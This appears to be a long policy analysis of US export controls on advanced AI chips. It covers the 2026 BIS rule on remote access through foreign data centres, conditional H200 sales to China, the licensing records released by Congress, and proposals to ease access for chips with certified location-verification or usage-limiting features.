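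The main provision requires a seller to get a licence before sending advanced chips to a data centre in any foreign country if it knows that the data centre gives, or will give, companies based in D:5 countries or Macau access to more than 12 million TPP in total. That is roughly 750 H100s (758, by National Law Review's count), 334 B200s or 223 B300s. Because BIS set the limit in TPP, it will allow fewer chips with each new generation unless BIS raises it. The abandoned AI Diffusion Rule would have let each customer buy 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence.

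The limit applies to the computing power that the covered companies can use, whatever the size of the data centre. A site with 100,000 H100s could rent those companies 700 without a licence. BIS adds up the capacity of data centres whose networks let them share work as a single unit, so an operator can't avoid the limit by spreading the chips over several linked buildings.

Five unconnected operators could apparently still rent out 700 chips each. A Chinese company would struggle to train one large model on chips spread out like that, but it could use them to run a finished model, since each query needs only a small group of chips. BIS can still address such cases by notifying individual firms that particular sales need a licence.

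The limit also applies when a customer from another country acts as a middleman, using the computing power to train models for a D:5 company or to supply models to one. If an operator starts serving covered companies above the limit after its chips have arrived, BIS treats the change as a transfer, and the operator itself needs a licence for it.

Two provisions soften the rule. Data centres that already served covered companies above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue. The rule also makes an exception for commercial recommender systems, the software that online shops and social media companies use to rank products and posts. The chips must do nothing else for the covered company, and the exporter must report the arrangement to BIS. The exception does not apply if the same system also writes text or makes images.

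Sellers now need a licence to ship advanced chips to anyone in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS considers the risk of diversion unusually high. The Commerce Secretary can add countries to the list. This part of the rule doesn't require a licence for buyers whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States, provided that the seller reports to BIS each month who received which chips. The rule also limits Chinese designers' use of foreign foundries.

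Supporters of denying chips to China did not get everything they wanted. BIS will decide both kinds of application case by case rather than presume refusal, and the January 2026 policy that opened H200 sales to China to case-by-case review still stands. A Chinese company might therefore get permission to buy H200s for a data centre in China while a data centre operator in Malaysia is still waiting for permission to rent it the same chips.

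### What the rule asks of a cloud firm

Most of the work falls on firms that must check their customers. To show that it did not know of a forbidden use, a chip seller must obtain the data centre's checks on its customers and be able to give them to BIS. The checks must identify who directly or indirectly owns or controls each customer, so that a Chinese parent cannot hide behind a subsidiary or a spin-off. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that knowledge includes awareness that something is highly probable. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the seller knew.

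This presumption changes the position of the careless cloud firm. Suppose two firms each have 5,000 H100s and rent 1,000 of them to a Chinese customer at an illustrative $2 per chip per hour, or about $17.5 million a year. The careful firm finds out who owns the customer and cuts it back to 757 chips. The other 243 brought in about $4.3 million a year, so if the firm takes three months to find new tenants for them, it loses about $1.1 million, plus the cost of the checks. The careless firm doesn't check who owns the customer and keeps all its income.

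When a careful firm and a careless one both want to buy the next generation of chips, the careful firm can hand over its records, but the careless firm has none, and a seller that supplies it anyway takes on the legal risk. BIS has given sellers a stronger reason to drop careless customers than the fines on resellers did. The threat of losing supply works best on firms that plan to grow. An operator that already has all the chips it wants can ignore its supplier's questions. It has only direct action by BIS to fear, and US courts may be far away.

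Some honest firms will struggle to carry out the checks. Colocation operators, which provide space, power and cooling for other people's machines, may know little about who ultimately uses the computing power, and most Malaysian operators are bound by confidentiality agreements. Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research quoted in The Straits Times, suggests a confidential channel through which operators could report to the authorities without exposing their clients' business.

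Firms may also be liable for past sales. BIS now says that a 2023 rule already required a licence for chips sold to a foreign data centre if a Chinese company used more than half of the centre's computing power, and it has told firms in breach to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past projects contestable, and National Law Review describes the position as retroactive.

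A cloud firm that relied on the usual reading of the law could now be penalized for it, while a firm that turned away Chinese customers gave up income out of a caution that looks wise only in hindsight. If BIS heavily punishes firms that relied on the usual reading, others may become more cautious than the rules require, and may also decide that reporting themselves is a mistake.

### Pressure on governments

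BIS has also warned governments that it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion. Greenberg Traurig lists the possible consequences as import restrictions, new licence requirements for chips, a lower export control status for the country, and Entity List designations or temporary export bans for the foreign firms and people involved. The first three would hurt a country's careful firms as well as its careless ones. BIS presumably wants to give governments a reason to police their own data centres, which it lacks the staff to do itself.

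Malaysia has a lot to lose. It has attracted nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said he would tell all 117 approved data-centre projects to comply. "Whoever is willing to comply, comply, then you can buy the chip," he told reporters, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions*. The government has also pledged to tell operators not to host or serve firms blacklisted by the United States.

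The threat explains only part of this. Malaysia tightened its rules on moving American AI chips in July 2026, and on 12 November, a few days before BIS published the rule, Johari announced a law requiring data centres to disclose their chip imports. American concern about smuggling was already public by then, though. In return, Johari wants the United States, as the producer, to vet buyers itself and tell Malaysia which companies plan to bring chips in. He also said he had not yet seen documents showing that data-centre tenants had re-exported chips.

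### Objections and replies

Singapore's cloud firms complain about competition. *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* (Garekar, 2026) describes a two-tier market in which local operators need licences while Amazon, Microsoft and Google do not. But the American firms' exemption covers only the licence for the five countries. WilmerHale notes that the limit on serving Chinese companies has no exception for data centres that American companies run abroad.

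Still, the complaint is largely right about new chips. A Singaporean firm with no Chinese customers must wait for a licence that its American rival doesn't need, and its customers may not wait. The rule thus gives some firms an advantage because of their nationality, which other firms cannot match through careful checking. Singapore's government says it is exploring "trusted access" for its companies with Washington, which would reduce the problem if BIS agreed.

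Others worry about investment. Ong Kian Ming, a former Malaysian deputy trade minister, told Bloomberg that the curbs would reduce demand for AI computing at both existing and new data centres in the region, according to the Korean news report *美, 동남아 데이터센터 정조준…중국 AI 반도체 우회 사용 차단* (박, 2026). The Malaysian bank CIMB estimates that in its worst case, with six months of disruption and a quarter of construction postponed, Malaysia's growth in 2027 would be 0.19 percentage points lower, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*.

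Malaysia's second finance minister, Amir Hamzah Azizan, played down the effect, saying that Western companies dominate large-scale computing there and mostly use it themselves. If so, the loss to the whole economy would be small and fall mainly on operators that built for Chinese tenants. Malaysia's data centres would also be supplying less computing power to China than supporters of denial fear.

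Lawyers question whether BIS had the power to make the rule. Its earlier advice on renting out computing capacity suggested that it did not, and it had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed a new law. The bill has not become law. BIS can answer that it is regulating what happens to chips after export, which it has long done, and that the new licence requirement applies to exporting or transferring the hardware.

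A court may or may not accept that, and the doubt gives firms a reason to wait. The rule's unusual origin gives them another. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule, and WilmerHale takes the wording as a sign that agencies disagreed about issuing it. In Stan (2026), *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, said, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". Rush Doshi, who handled China policy on Biden's National Security Council, attributed the rule to the controversy surrounding Jensen Huang, who had just resigned as Nvidia's chief executive. A firm that agrees with Doshi may expect the pressure to fade.

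The rule also doesn't cover data centres inside the United States, so Chinese companies can still lease computing power there. The Straits Times reports this as a loophole but doubts that the big American cloud firms would risk supplying Chinese competitors. Supporters of denying chips worry less about these data centres than about one in Johor, because American investigators can visit them and a court can order their owners to stop leasing to Chinese companies.

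China's government objects to the whole approach. Its foreign ministry called the rule "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction" (Xinhua, *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"*, 2026), and its commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States persists (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026). Fahy thinks China could tighten its controls on critical minerals.

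Supporters of denying chips have no easy reply to that. When they claim that refusing to sell costs American producers little, they count only the lost chip sales. In 2025 Washington backed down on chip-design software controls in return for rare earth magnets, which gives Beijing reason to think that this kind of pressure works.

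## The case for selling under conditions

Nvidia and its allies in Washington think that refusing to sell chips to China harms the United States far beyond the lost orders. They expect a Chinese company that cannot buy American chips to buy from a Chinese chipmaker, which will spend the money on making better chips. They would still withhold some chips from China. Huang (2026), in *Statement of Jensen Huang*, told the Senate Banking Committee that the world's AI should run on American technology, but that the United States should get the most advanced chips first and more of them than any other country.

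The Trump administration adopted a version of this position in December 2025, when the president said Nvidia could sell China the H200, a chip now two generations behind the company's best, if the government received 25% of the sales. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) quotes BIS head Jeffrey Kessler as saying that sales "under controlled conditions will strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

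### Money for rivals and money for research

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, made the fullest version of the argument in 2025. Its *Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership* argues that the controls gave Chinese firms more reason to replace American suppliers and a bigger market in which to do so. Huang compared chips with 5G phone networks, where he thinks the United States let China take the lead. In remarks to Congress reported in IBTimes UK's *'We Cannot Make the Same Mistake'*, he argued that Huawei could develop its products in a protected home market and then expand abroad.

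The home market matters because designing a chip costs about the same however many the designer sells. Suppose a design costs $1 billion. If Huawei sells 100,000 of the chips, it has to recover $10,000 on each. If export controls lead to another 400,000 orders at home, it has to recover only $2,000 on each, and can charge $8,000 less per chip in countries where it competes with Nvidia.

Selling American chips to China takes orders away from Huawei only if Huawei could have made chips to fill them. The think tank CNAS (2026) calculated that the January 2026 rule would let China buy almost 900,000 chips equivalent to the H200, more than twice the expected output of Chinese factories that year. If those factories already sell everything they make, an H200 sold to Alibaba takes no order away from Huawei and adds to China's computing power.

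ITIF would keep the controls on chipmaking machines because it considers it easier to control "the fishing rod than the fish". But the better those controls work, the less a Chinese chipmaker can do with revenue from customers Nvidia had to refuse. The argument about rivals therefore applies mostly to later years, when backfill has had time to grow.

ITIF also says that the American market alone is too small to support a leading chip company, which needs worldwide sales to pay for its next products. This argument is hard to apply to Nvidia at the moment because it still sells to the rest of the world. Its revenue was $115.8 billion in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, about double that of a year earlier. CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* reports that the licensed chips it sold to China made up about 2% of that quarter's revenue.

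Huang has valued China's AI market at $50 billion. Winning all of it would add about 11% to Nvidia's sales at their current rate. The investment bank Jefferies thought the November rule on remote access could cost Nvidia between $44 billion and $62 billion of next year's data-centre revenue, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, replied that total revenue would not be affected because of the backlog of orders. Lost sales would do more harm to a smaller designer with no queue of customers, or to Nvidia once the boom ends.

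### Keeping customers dependent

Huang also argues that buyers who use American chips come to depend on them. Programmers write AI software with the chipmaker's tools, such as Nvidia's CUDA, and have to rewrite much of it before it runs well on another maker's chips.

Suppose a Chinese rival offers a chip that does the same work for $10,000 less, and moving a company's software to it costs $200 million. A company that needs 10,000 chips would save only $100 million by switching, so it stays with Nvidia. If the US government bars it from buying Nvidia's chips, it has to spend the $200 million anyway. Even if the government later lifts the ban, the company has no reason to return unless Nvidia matches the rival's price. Nvidia can therefore lose customers for much longer than the control lasts. Huang said in October 2025 that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had gone from 95% to zero, according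 to CBS News' *After evasive House hearing, here's what Jensen Huang previously said about China*.

Nvidia's hold is weakest on the largest buyers. In this example, a company that needs 50,000 chips would save $500 million by switching from Nvidia, so it would switch whatever the US government does.

Dependence gives the United States leverage only if the government could cut customers off, and the customers know that. Buyers who have seen Washington ban sales, allow them and ban them again have good reason to pay for a second supplier, and China's government, which limits purchases of American chips, is pushing its companies in the same direction. Selling is more likely to create dependence if buyers expect the sales to continue.

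Conditional sales appeal to producers because a licence brings revenue, while complying with a ban only spares them punishment. ITIF complains that Nvidia designed the H20 to fit the rules and then lost $5.5 billion when the government changed them. A published list of conditions would, in principle, let a producer know what it must do to earn the sale.

### The January 2026 conditions

According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, exporters must meet a list of conditions to get case-by-case review under the rule it put into force on 15 January 2026. The rule does not guarantee anyone a licence.

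The chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, and it must have been on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule. Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X both qualify. *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s*, from the think tank IAPS, points out that the tariff covers only those two chips, which suggests that the government meant to approve no others.

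Only exports from the United States to users in China or Macau qualify. BIS still presumes denial for chips shipped directly from a foreign factory to China and for sales to Chinese-owned data centres elsewhere. A chip made in Taiwan must therefore go to the United States first, where a laboratory can test it and customs officers can collect the tariff.

The exporter then has to show that China gets no more than half as much of the product as American customers do. BIS measures this in TPP and counts every chip of that model shipped for use in the United States since the model went on sale there. If American customers have received 2 million H200s, China can have 1 million. A chip designed only for China has no American sales, so its allowance is zero. The allowance also stops growing when American customers move to newer models, unless the producer can keep selling them the old one.

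The exporter must certify that its sales to China will not delay any existing or new American order for any of its advanced chips, allowing for normal lead times. It must also certify that the sales will not take foundry capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for users in the United States.

Several conditions concern the buyer. The exporter confirms that the chips are not for military, intelligence or weapons use, and that no military or blacklisted organisation will get remote access to them. It sends BIS a description of how the buyer screens its customers and protects the building, and a list of any remote users from China and seven other countries. If the buyer rents out computing power, the exporter must verify that the buyer will not share the weights (the numbers that make up a finished model) of models trained on the chips with users not named in the licence application,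 unless BIS agrees.

Finally, an independent laboratory headquartered in the United States must check every shipment before it leaves the country. The laboratory must own no stake in any party to the sale and earn nothing from the export except its fee. It can choose which sample to test. BIS may disqualify a laboratory at any time and for any reason, and exporters that use it then lose access to case-by-case review until they name another.

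### What a producer can prove

The conditions vary a lot in how much evidence an honest exporter could offer:

| Condition | What the exporter can show | What BIS must take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Chip speed and memory | Laboratory results for a sample | That the rest of the shipment matches |
| 50% cap | Its own sales records | That American buyers kept their chips in the country |
| No delay to American orders | Order books and delivery dates | What the factories would have made without the Chinese orders |
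| No military use | The buyer's ownership and stated purpose | What the buyer does after delivery |
| Screening of remote users | The buyer's written procedures and list of users | That the buyer follows the procedures and has listed everyone |
| Physical security | A description of the site | That the chips stay there |

The laboratory test is the most reliable check. If 5% of the chips in a large shipment were secretly a faster model, a laboratory that tested 50 at random would have a 92% chance of finding at least one. If only 1% were, the chance would be about 39%. But Nvidia sells the H200 around the world and would gain little from mislabelling it, so the test guards against something unlikely to happen. BIS said in January that testing would verify the chips' "performance and security", according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026),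 but the rule names only performance figures, such as TPP and memory bandwidth, for the laboratory to confirm.

The cap is also fairly easy to check, because BIS can compare the exporter's figures with its customers' records.

Promises about American supply are much harder to judge. Chris McGuire, a former US official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, argues that no exporter can credibly make them while high-bandwidth memory is scarce. Chips for China use memory that could have gone into other chips. But he also argues in *The New AI Chip Export Policy to China* that the Commerce Department would find it difficult or impossible to prove that an exporter knew its certificate was false.

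Kress's remark about Nvidia's backlog illustrates the difficulty. If customers are already waiting for Nvidia's newest chips, the certificate can be true only if the wait counts as a normal lead time, or the H200s for China come from stock or use capacity the newer chips don't need. Nvidia may be able to show one of these, but an outsider would have to see its factory contracts to check.

The promises about Chinese buyers depend on what happens inside Chinese data centres, which BIS has little chance of inspecting. A careful exporter might visit the site, while a careless one can forward the buyer's paperwork unread, and BIS receives much the same documents from both. The careless exporter then has the same advantage as a reseller that skips its checks.

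### The government's share

In August 2025, the US government let Nvidia sell the H20 in China again in return for 15% of the revenue. For the H200 it chose 25%, which customs officers collect as an import tariff when the chips enter the United States on their way to China. The government probably chose a tariff this time because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the Export Control Reform Act, the law under which BIS issues licences, bars it from charging a fee for an application.

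A share of revenue cuts the seller's profit by more than its percentage suggests. Take a chip that sells for $30,000 and costs $15,000 to make and sell. A 15% share takes $4,500, or 30% of the profit. A 25% share takes $7,500, which is half. To earn its original $15,000 per chip, the seller would have to raise the price by 18% to about $35,300 with the 15% share, and by a third to $40,000 with the 25% share. In general:

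price needed = original price ÷ (1 − government's share)

A tariff comes to the same amount only if customs officers value the chip at its final price. If they valued it at $20,000 on arrival, the tariff would be $5,000. But the timing is worse for the seller, which owes the tariff when the chip enters the United States, even if the chip never reaches the buyer.

A higher price works against the aim of keeping Chinese buyers on American chips. ITIF reported in 2025 that analysts expected Huawei's next chips to match the H100 at 60% to 70% of its cost. If Nvidia raised its price by a third to cover the charge, Huawei's chips would cost about half as much.

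However, Nvidia may not be able to pass on the charge. When BIS limits the number of chips, Nvidia can already ask for as much as the keenest buyers will pay, and a tariff does not make them willing to pay more. The government therefore takes the charge out of the extra profit that Nvidia earns from scarcity.

In a shortage, the charge gives Nvidia a financial reason to do what it has certified about American supply, without BIS having to check. If American customers will pay $30,000 for the chip, Nvidia earns more by serving them first unless a Chinese buyer offers over $40,000. The drawback is that the government now earns money from each licensed sale. If the $2.4 billion of chips Nvidia sold to China in its third quarter had all been H200s, valued by customs at their sale price, the tariff would have raised $600 million.

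### What BIS approved and what Nvidia sold

The House Foreign Affairs Committee published the licensing records on 19 November 2026. Such records are normally confidential, but the Export Control Reform Act lets Congress release them when secrecy would harm the national interest. According to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026), companies asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China and BIS approved more than 879,000. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) lists 879,868 approved chips, about 26% of the request.

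The tables, dated 11 May 2026, mark the transactions "Approved, not shipped" (EconoTimes, *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China*, 2026). Seven of the approvals listed in the article are for exactly 75,000 chips, which looks like a limit on what one buyer could get from one supplier. ByteDance and Tencent each got permission for 150,000 by having one company in the group buy from Nvidia and another from AMD. Such a limit would have helped AMD, because a buyer that wanted more than 75,000 chips would have had to go to a second supplier.

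Kessler told Congress in July that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far", according to the Reuters reporters Shepardson and Freifeld. Sales then picked up, and Nvidia reported $2.4 billion for the quarter to 25 October from all licensed chips of the Hopper generation, which includes the H200. At an illustrative $30,000 each, that would be about 80,000 chips, or 9% of the number BIS had approved for Nvidia and AMD together by May.

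About 600,000 more H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting China's permission to enter the mainland, according to Reuters figures in Financial Express. At the same price they would be worth $18 billion, so Nvidia cannot have counted most of them in that quarter's sales.

On 17 November, a day after BIS published the remote access rule, Kress said that Nvidia had stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips to China and had left them out of its forecasts. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* reports that she gave no reason. Nvidia also formed a board committee on national security and export controls. Dilin Wu, a strategist at the broker Pepperstone, told Agence France-Presse that Nvidia seemed to be trying to reassure regulators, according to CBS News. Giving up 2% of revenue is a cheap way to do that when other customers are waiting for chips.

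### Whether the conditions can work

McGuire calls the policy "strategically incoherent". He argues that if BIS applied the conditions faithfully, they would block most or all of the exports, because exporters could not honestly certify American supply or vouch for buyers with ties to China's armed forces. Applied loosely, the conditions would in his view protect nothing. He concludes that the United States should sell China no AI chips.

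McGuire estimated that selling China 1 million H200s would increase the computing power it installed in 2026 by 250%, compared with relying only on its own chips. That baseline leaves out smuggled chips and rented computing, so the actual percentage increase in computing power available to Chinese companies would be smaller. CNAS called the safeguards "almost entirely unenforceable" and described the rule as a statement of current policy, since the administration can change it or approve exports above its limits at any time.

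Defenders of conditional sales point to the number of refusals. Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at Bernstein, told CNBC that approving about one chip in four did not sound like approving everything "willy nilly", according to Inquisitr. Nvidia said the review took more than half a year and imposed strict conditions and limited volumes, and BIS said several agencies had input into its decisions.

The one-in-four figure makes BIS look stricter than it was, though. BIS approved 879,868 chips, close to the roughly 900,000 that CNAS thought the cap would allow in total. McGuire estimated the cap at 1 million H200s and perhaps another 1 million H100s, in which case BIS approved less than half. On either estimate, BIS may have refused chips only because companies asked for far more than the rule permitted.

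The House committee also found signs that BIS accepted what applicants told it. Nvidia and AMD rated the risk of diversion as "low" in every application. Nvidia's applications named two firms, Maginfra and New Matrix, that Brian Mast, the committee's Republican chairman, called suspected "smuggling fronts". The New York Times found empty offices at both, and links to sanctioned companies. Mast did not say whether BIS had approved sales involving them. Nvidia says all its shipments were legal and authorised by BIS.

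McGuire adds that companies on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies received more than 30% of the approved chips. Approvals for Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD add up to about 31%. But some buyers were added to the list only after BIS had approved their licences, and being on it does not automatically disqualify a buyer, because the rule uses BIS's own definition of a military user.

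Defenders could also answer that BIS does not need to prove that a certificate is false. Licences are discretionary, so if BIS suspects a false certificate, it can refuse the exporter's next application, which costs a firm like Nvidia far more than a fine. This is a serious reply, because an exporter that wants to sell every year has reason to be careful even about promises that nobody can check. But the threat depends on BIS having the time and the will to refuse.

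Kessler described the enforcement staff as overburdened at the July hearing, where he defended a request for $215 million more, Legis1 reported. Three people said he had pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

The sales record doesn't settle the argument. Few chips arrived at first because China's government was restricting purchases, and Nvidia then stopped the shipments. So far, nobody has seen how the conditions work with hundreds of thousands of chips inside China.

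McGuire's longer-term worry is that BIS will reuse the formula for newer chips. He calculates that if BIS allowed China half as many of Nvidia's GB300s as American customers had bought, China could get 2.5 million of them and add more than ten times as much computing power in 2027 as its own chips would provide. The administration has so far refused to let Nvidia sell that generation to China. Some in Congress do not want to leave the decision to the administration. The House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 2 in January 2026 for a bill by Mast to restrict AI chip exports to China, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026).

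## The case for easier access for chips with certified security features

The January 2026 conditions cover who is buying, how many chips they buy, and what they have promised. Other policy researchers propose that BIS let producers sell a chip more freely if it has features that make it harder to smuggle or misuse.

*Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* (2025), by Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, sets out a detailed version of this idea. Burga argues that restrictions should depend on how easy a technology is to smuggle or misuse, and that BIS should announce in advance which properties would earn a future chip lighter treatment, leaving companies to develop them.

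Burga objects that ordinary controls spread. Chips banned for sale to China still reach it through other countries, so BIS extends the restrictions to those countries too. By his count, the restrictions grew from China and a few other embargoed countries in 2022 to all but 18 countries in 2025. Wide restrictions push buyers towards suppliers outside the United States, and they have no effect on chips that have already been smuggled.

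Burga proposes easier access for allied and neutral countries. He would not extend it to China or Russia, because he thinks a determined government could defeat any security feature.

### A smaller allowance, unless the chip has a certificate

Burga started from a licence exception called Low Processing Performance, which would have let a company in most of the world import 26.9 million TPP of advanced chips (about 1,700 H100s) a year without a licence. The exception set no limit on the total for a country. Burga expected smugglers to exploit this by setting up shell companies, which anyone can do online within days for a few thousand dollars.

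He proposed cutting the allowance in riskier countries to 3.2 million TPP, or 200 H100s. Chips with a new "High Security" certificate from BIS would keep the old allowance, equivalent to 1,700 H100s. He defined the riskier countries as those in two groups that BIS already watches because of national security or missile proliferation concerns, plus India, Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines, Singapore and Thailand.

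A smuggler who wanted 10,000 uncertified chips would need six shell companies under the old allowance and 50 under the new one. Registering 44 more companies would cost very little compared with the $250 million the chips are worth, but it would make detection much more likely. If each company had an illustrative 5% chance of attracting an investigator, all six would escape notice about 74% of the time, but all 50 would do so only about 8% of the time.

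Burga valued 1,700 H100s at $42.5 million, or $25,000 each. A producer without the certificate could sell each customer in a riskier country $5 million of chips a year without a licence. The certificate would let it sell each customer 1,500 more chips a year, worth $37.5 million. If half the price is profit, as in the earlier examples, the certificate is worth up to $18.75 million in extra profit per customer per year.

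Most customers would be worth less than that. A customer that wants 600 chips adds only $10 million of sales, and one that wants 50,000 needs a licence for nearly all of them even if they are certified. The producer can also apply for licences to sell uncertified chips, and where BIS would have approved the sale anyway, the certificate saves only the wait for a licence. In a shortage like that of 2026, a producer that can't sell chips to a customer in Thailand can sell them to one in Texas instead.

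Certification is more likely to give designers a reason to add cheap security features than expensive ones. Suppose it affects 2% of a designer's sales, and the designer has to build the feature into every chip. At a profit of $12,500 per chip, the feature is worth adding only if it costs less than $250 per chip. New firmware might cost less than that, but redesigned silicon probably would not.

Competition could raise the reward for certification. If AMD had a certificate and Nvidia did not, then without a licence AMD could sell a Malaysian company 1,700 chips and Nvidia could sell it only 200. Burga hopes for such a "race to the top". It would work best when chips are plentiful and producers have to compete for customers.

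### Earning the certificate and losing it

Burga's draft rule would take effect in two stages. From 60 days after publication, a chip could qualify if the exporter and BIS could regularly check that it had not moved to a forbidden country, for instance by timing signals between the chip and nearby servers. From 10 months after publication, a chip could also qualify if it had features that made it much less useful for forbidden work, such as training large AI models. For example, the chip might not run at full speed unless someone renewed its operating licence, or its links to other chips might slow down. Either kind of feature would have to resist or reveal tampering, and removing it from many chips would have to be expensive.

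The gap between the dates reflects how ready the features are. Burga says the most advanced chips already have what they need for location checks, while some limits on use could take years of research. But his draft joins the two kinds of feature with "and/or". If BIS read that as "or", a producer that had met the location requirement would have no reason to develop the harder feature.

A producer would apply once for each chip model, and the approval would cover every identical chip. BIS could process applications faster for models that used a mechanism it had already approved. Burga contrasts this with an existing licence exception that requires a notice for each shipment, which he says has been cumbersome for both BIS and industry.

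He would also have BIS set goals and judge each application at its discretion, because nobody can write a precise specification for a feature that does not exist yet. This protects the government from a badly written standard, but a producer must pay to develop a feature before it knows whether BIS will accept it. A firm that sees a 50% chance that BIS will reject its design will spend half as much on it as it would if approval were certain.

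Producers would have to prove that their features work, since BIS lacks the staff and expertise to run the tests itself. They could hire independent evaluators, pay outsiders to find flaws, or introduce a feature gradually and see how it holds up. The Defense Department and the National Institute of Standards and Technology would help BIS judge the evidence.

BIS could revoke the certificate if a feature stopped meeting the requirements. The allowance would then fall from 1,700 chips to 200, but the chips already sold would stay where they were. Producers would also have to tell BIS immediately if they learned that someone had bypassed a feature.

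The duty to report flaws falls hardest on careful producers. A producer that keeps paying hackers to attack its chips will find flaws, report them and perhaps lose its certificate, while one that stops testing after approval will have nothing to report. Burga would require regular reports on whether certified chips still comply, but the producer would write them. BIS could reduce the problem by requiring continued outside testing for a producer to keep its certificate.

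### Why a reward

Burga prefers a reward to a requirement because a requirement could force producers to install features that are not yet commercially viable. He makes an exception for well-understood features such as location checks, which he says it would be reasonable to require on every exported chip. Other features still need research before they can work well without slowing the chip or raising its price too much. A reward lets producers try to develop these features without losing their exports if they fail.

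He also argues that his proposal carries little security risk and that the government could only gain from it. If every producer ignored it, buyers in riskier countries would get 200 chips without a licence instead of 1,700. If producers took it up and the features turned out to be useless, buyers would get 1,700, which the rules already allowed.

### What could replace the allowance

That argument depended on an allowance that no longer exists. Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* explains that the allowance was part of the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS never enforced the rule and removed it in November 2026.

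Its replacement is stricter in most of the places that worried Burga. Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, all on his list, are among the five countries newly subject to a licence requirement. Morrison Foerster notes that the November rule also restored the earlier requirements for the two groups BIS watches. A Malaysian company with no American parent now needs a licence for even one H100. India and the Philippines are on Burga's list but not among the five, and certification can't make access easier where no licence is required.

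BIS could let buyers in the five countries import a limited number of certified chips without a licence. That would be a real reward, because buyers would otherwise have to apply for a licence that BIS may refuse. But it would loosen the rules, so Burga's assurance that the government cannot lose would no longer hold. If the feature failed, a shell company could get 1,700 chips that BIS might otherwise have stopped. BIS could limit the damage by starting with an allowance of 200 certified chips and raising it if the feature worked.

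BIS could instead keep the licence requirement and presume approval for certified chips. It would still know who each buyer was, which matters because a location check can't show whether a Chinese company is renting the chip. Sellers of certified chips would get faster and more predictable decisions. That would be a large benefit if licences for the region took as long as Nvidia's H200 licences for China, which took more than half a year.

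Certification could also address Singapore's complaint that local cloud firms need licences while American ones do not. BIS could extend the exemption to any operator that uses only certified chips and reports on them each month, as sellers to American firms already must. Eligibility would then depend more on security than on nationality, though BIS would still need to trust the operator's customer checks. BIS is taking comments on the rule until 19 January 2027, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), so supporters of certified chips can ask for an exception.

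### Two bargains over encryption

Burga's precedent is a 2016 BIS rule about data. Sending controlled technical information to a foreign server can count as an export, just like shipping a machine. BIS exempted data from the normal restrictions if the sender encrypted it strongly enough. According to Burga, consultants advised companies to meet the standard because it simplified compliance and let them serve customers who needed to move sensitive data abroad. The government later added a similar exemption to its arms-export rules, and all the major American cloud companies now offer services that meet the BIS standard and advertise the fact.

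An earlier bargain, over encryption software, had a different outcome. In the mid-1990s the US government generally let companies export mass-market software only if its encryption keys were no longer than 40 bits. In October 1996 the Clinton administration offered to let companies export 56-bit products, which have 65,536 times as many possible keys for an eavesdropper to try, for up to two years. In return, companies had to commit to building key recovery, a way for the authorities to obtain a user's key when they had legal grounds. The government would renew the permission every six months if a company was keeping to its plan.

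Companies took the offer, but key recovery did not become standard in commercial software. In September 1998 the administration announced that it would drop the condition for 56-bit products, and in January 2000 it allowed exports of most commercial encryption of any strength after a technical review. A company that had spent heavily on key recovery ended up with the same export rights as one that had done little.

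These cases differ in two ways that matter for chips. The first is whether customers wanted the feature. Cloud customers in 2016 wanted their data encrypted anyway, so encryption helped sell the product. Few software buyers in 1996 wanted a way for a government to read their files, and foreign companies could sell them products without one. Foreign chip buyers may also not want a processor that reports its location, and may object more strongly to one that an American company could slow down.

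The two policies also differed in when they gave the reward. The 1996 offer rewarded a promise, while the 2016 exemption applied only to data that the sender had already encrypted. Burga's certificate would avoid the 1996 mistake, because a producer would get nothing until its chip had the feature. It could still have the 1996 problem of reversal. The record of the past two years gives producers grounds to expect BIS to relax the rules for everyone, and if they do expect it, they have reason to wait, as the option value example showed.

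Location checks look more like the 2016 case, since the technology exists and customers lose little performance. Limits on use look more like key recovery. Burga draws a similar distinction between features that are ready and features that need research.

### The Chip Security Act

Congress has been working on a compulsory version. The *Chip Security Act*, which Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced in May 2025, would have given the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on every advanced chip exported from the United States. The bill also included the hope that better detection of smuggling would allow more flexible controls and larger shipments to partner countries.

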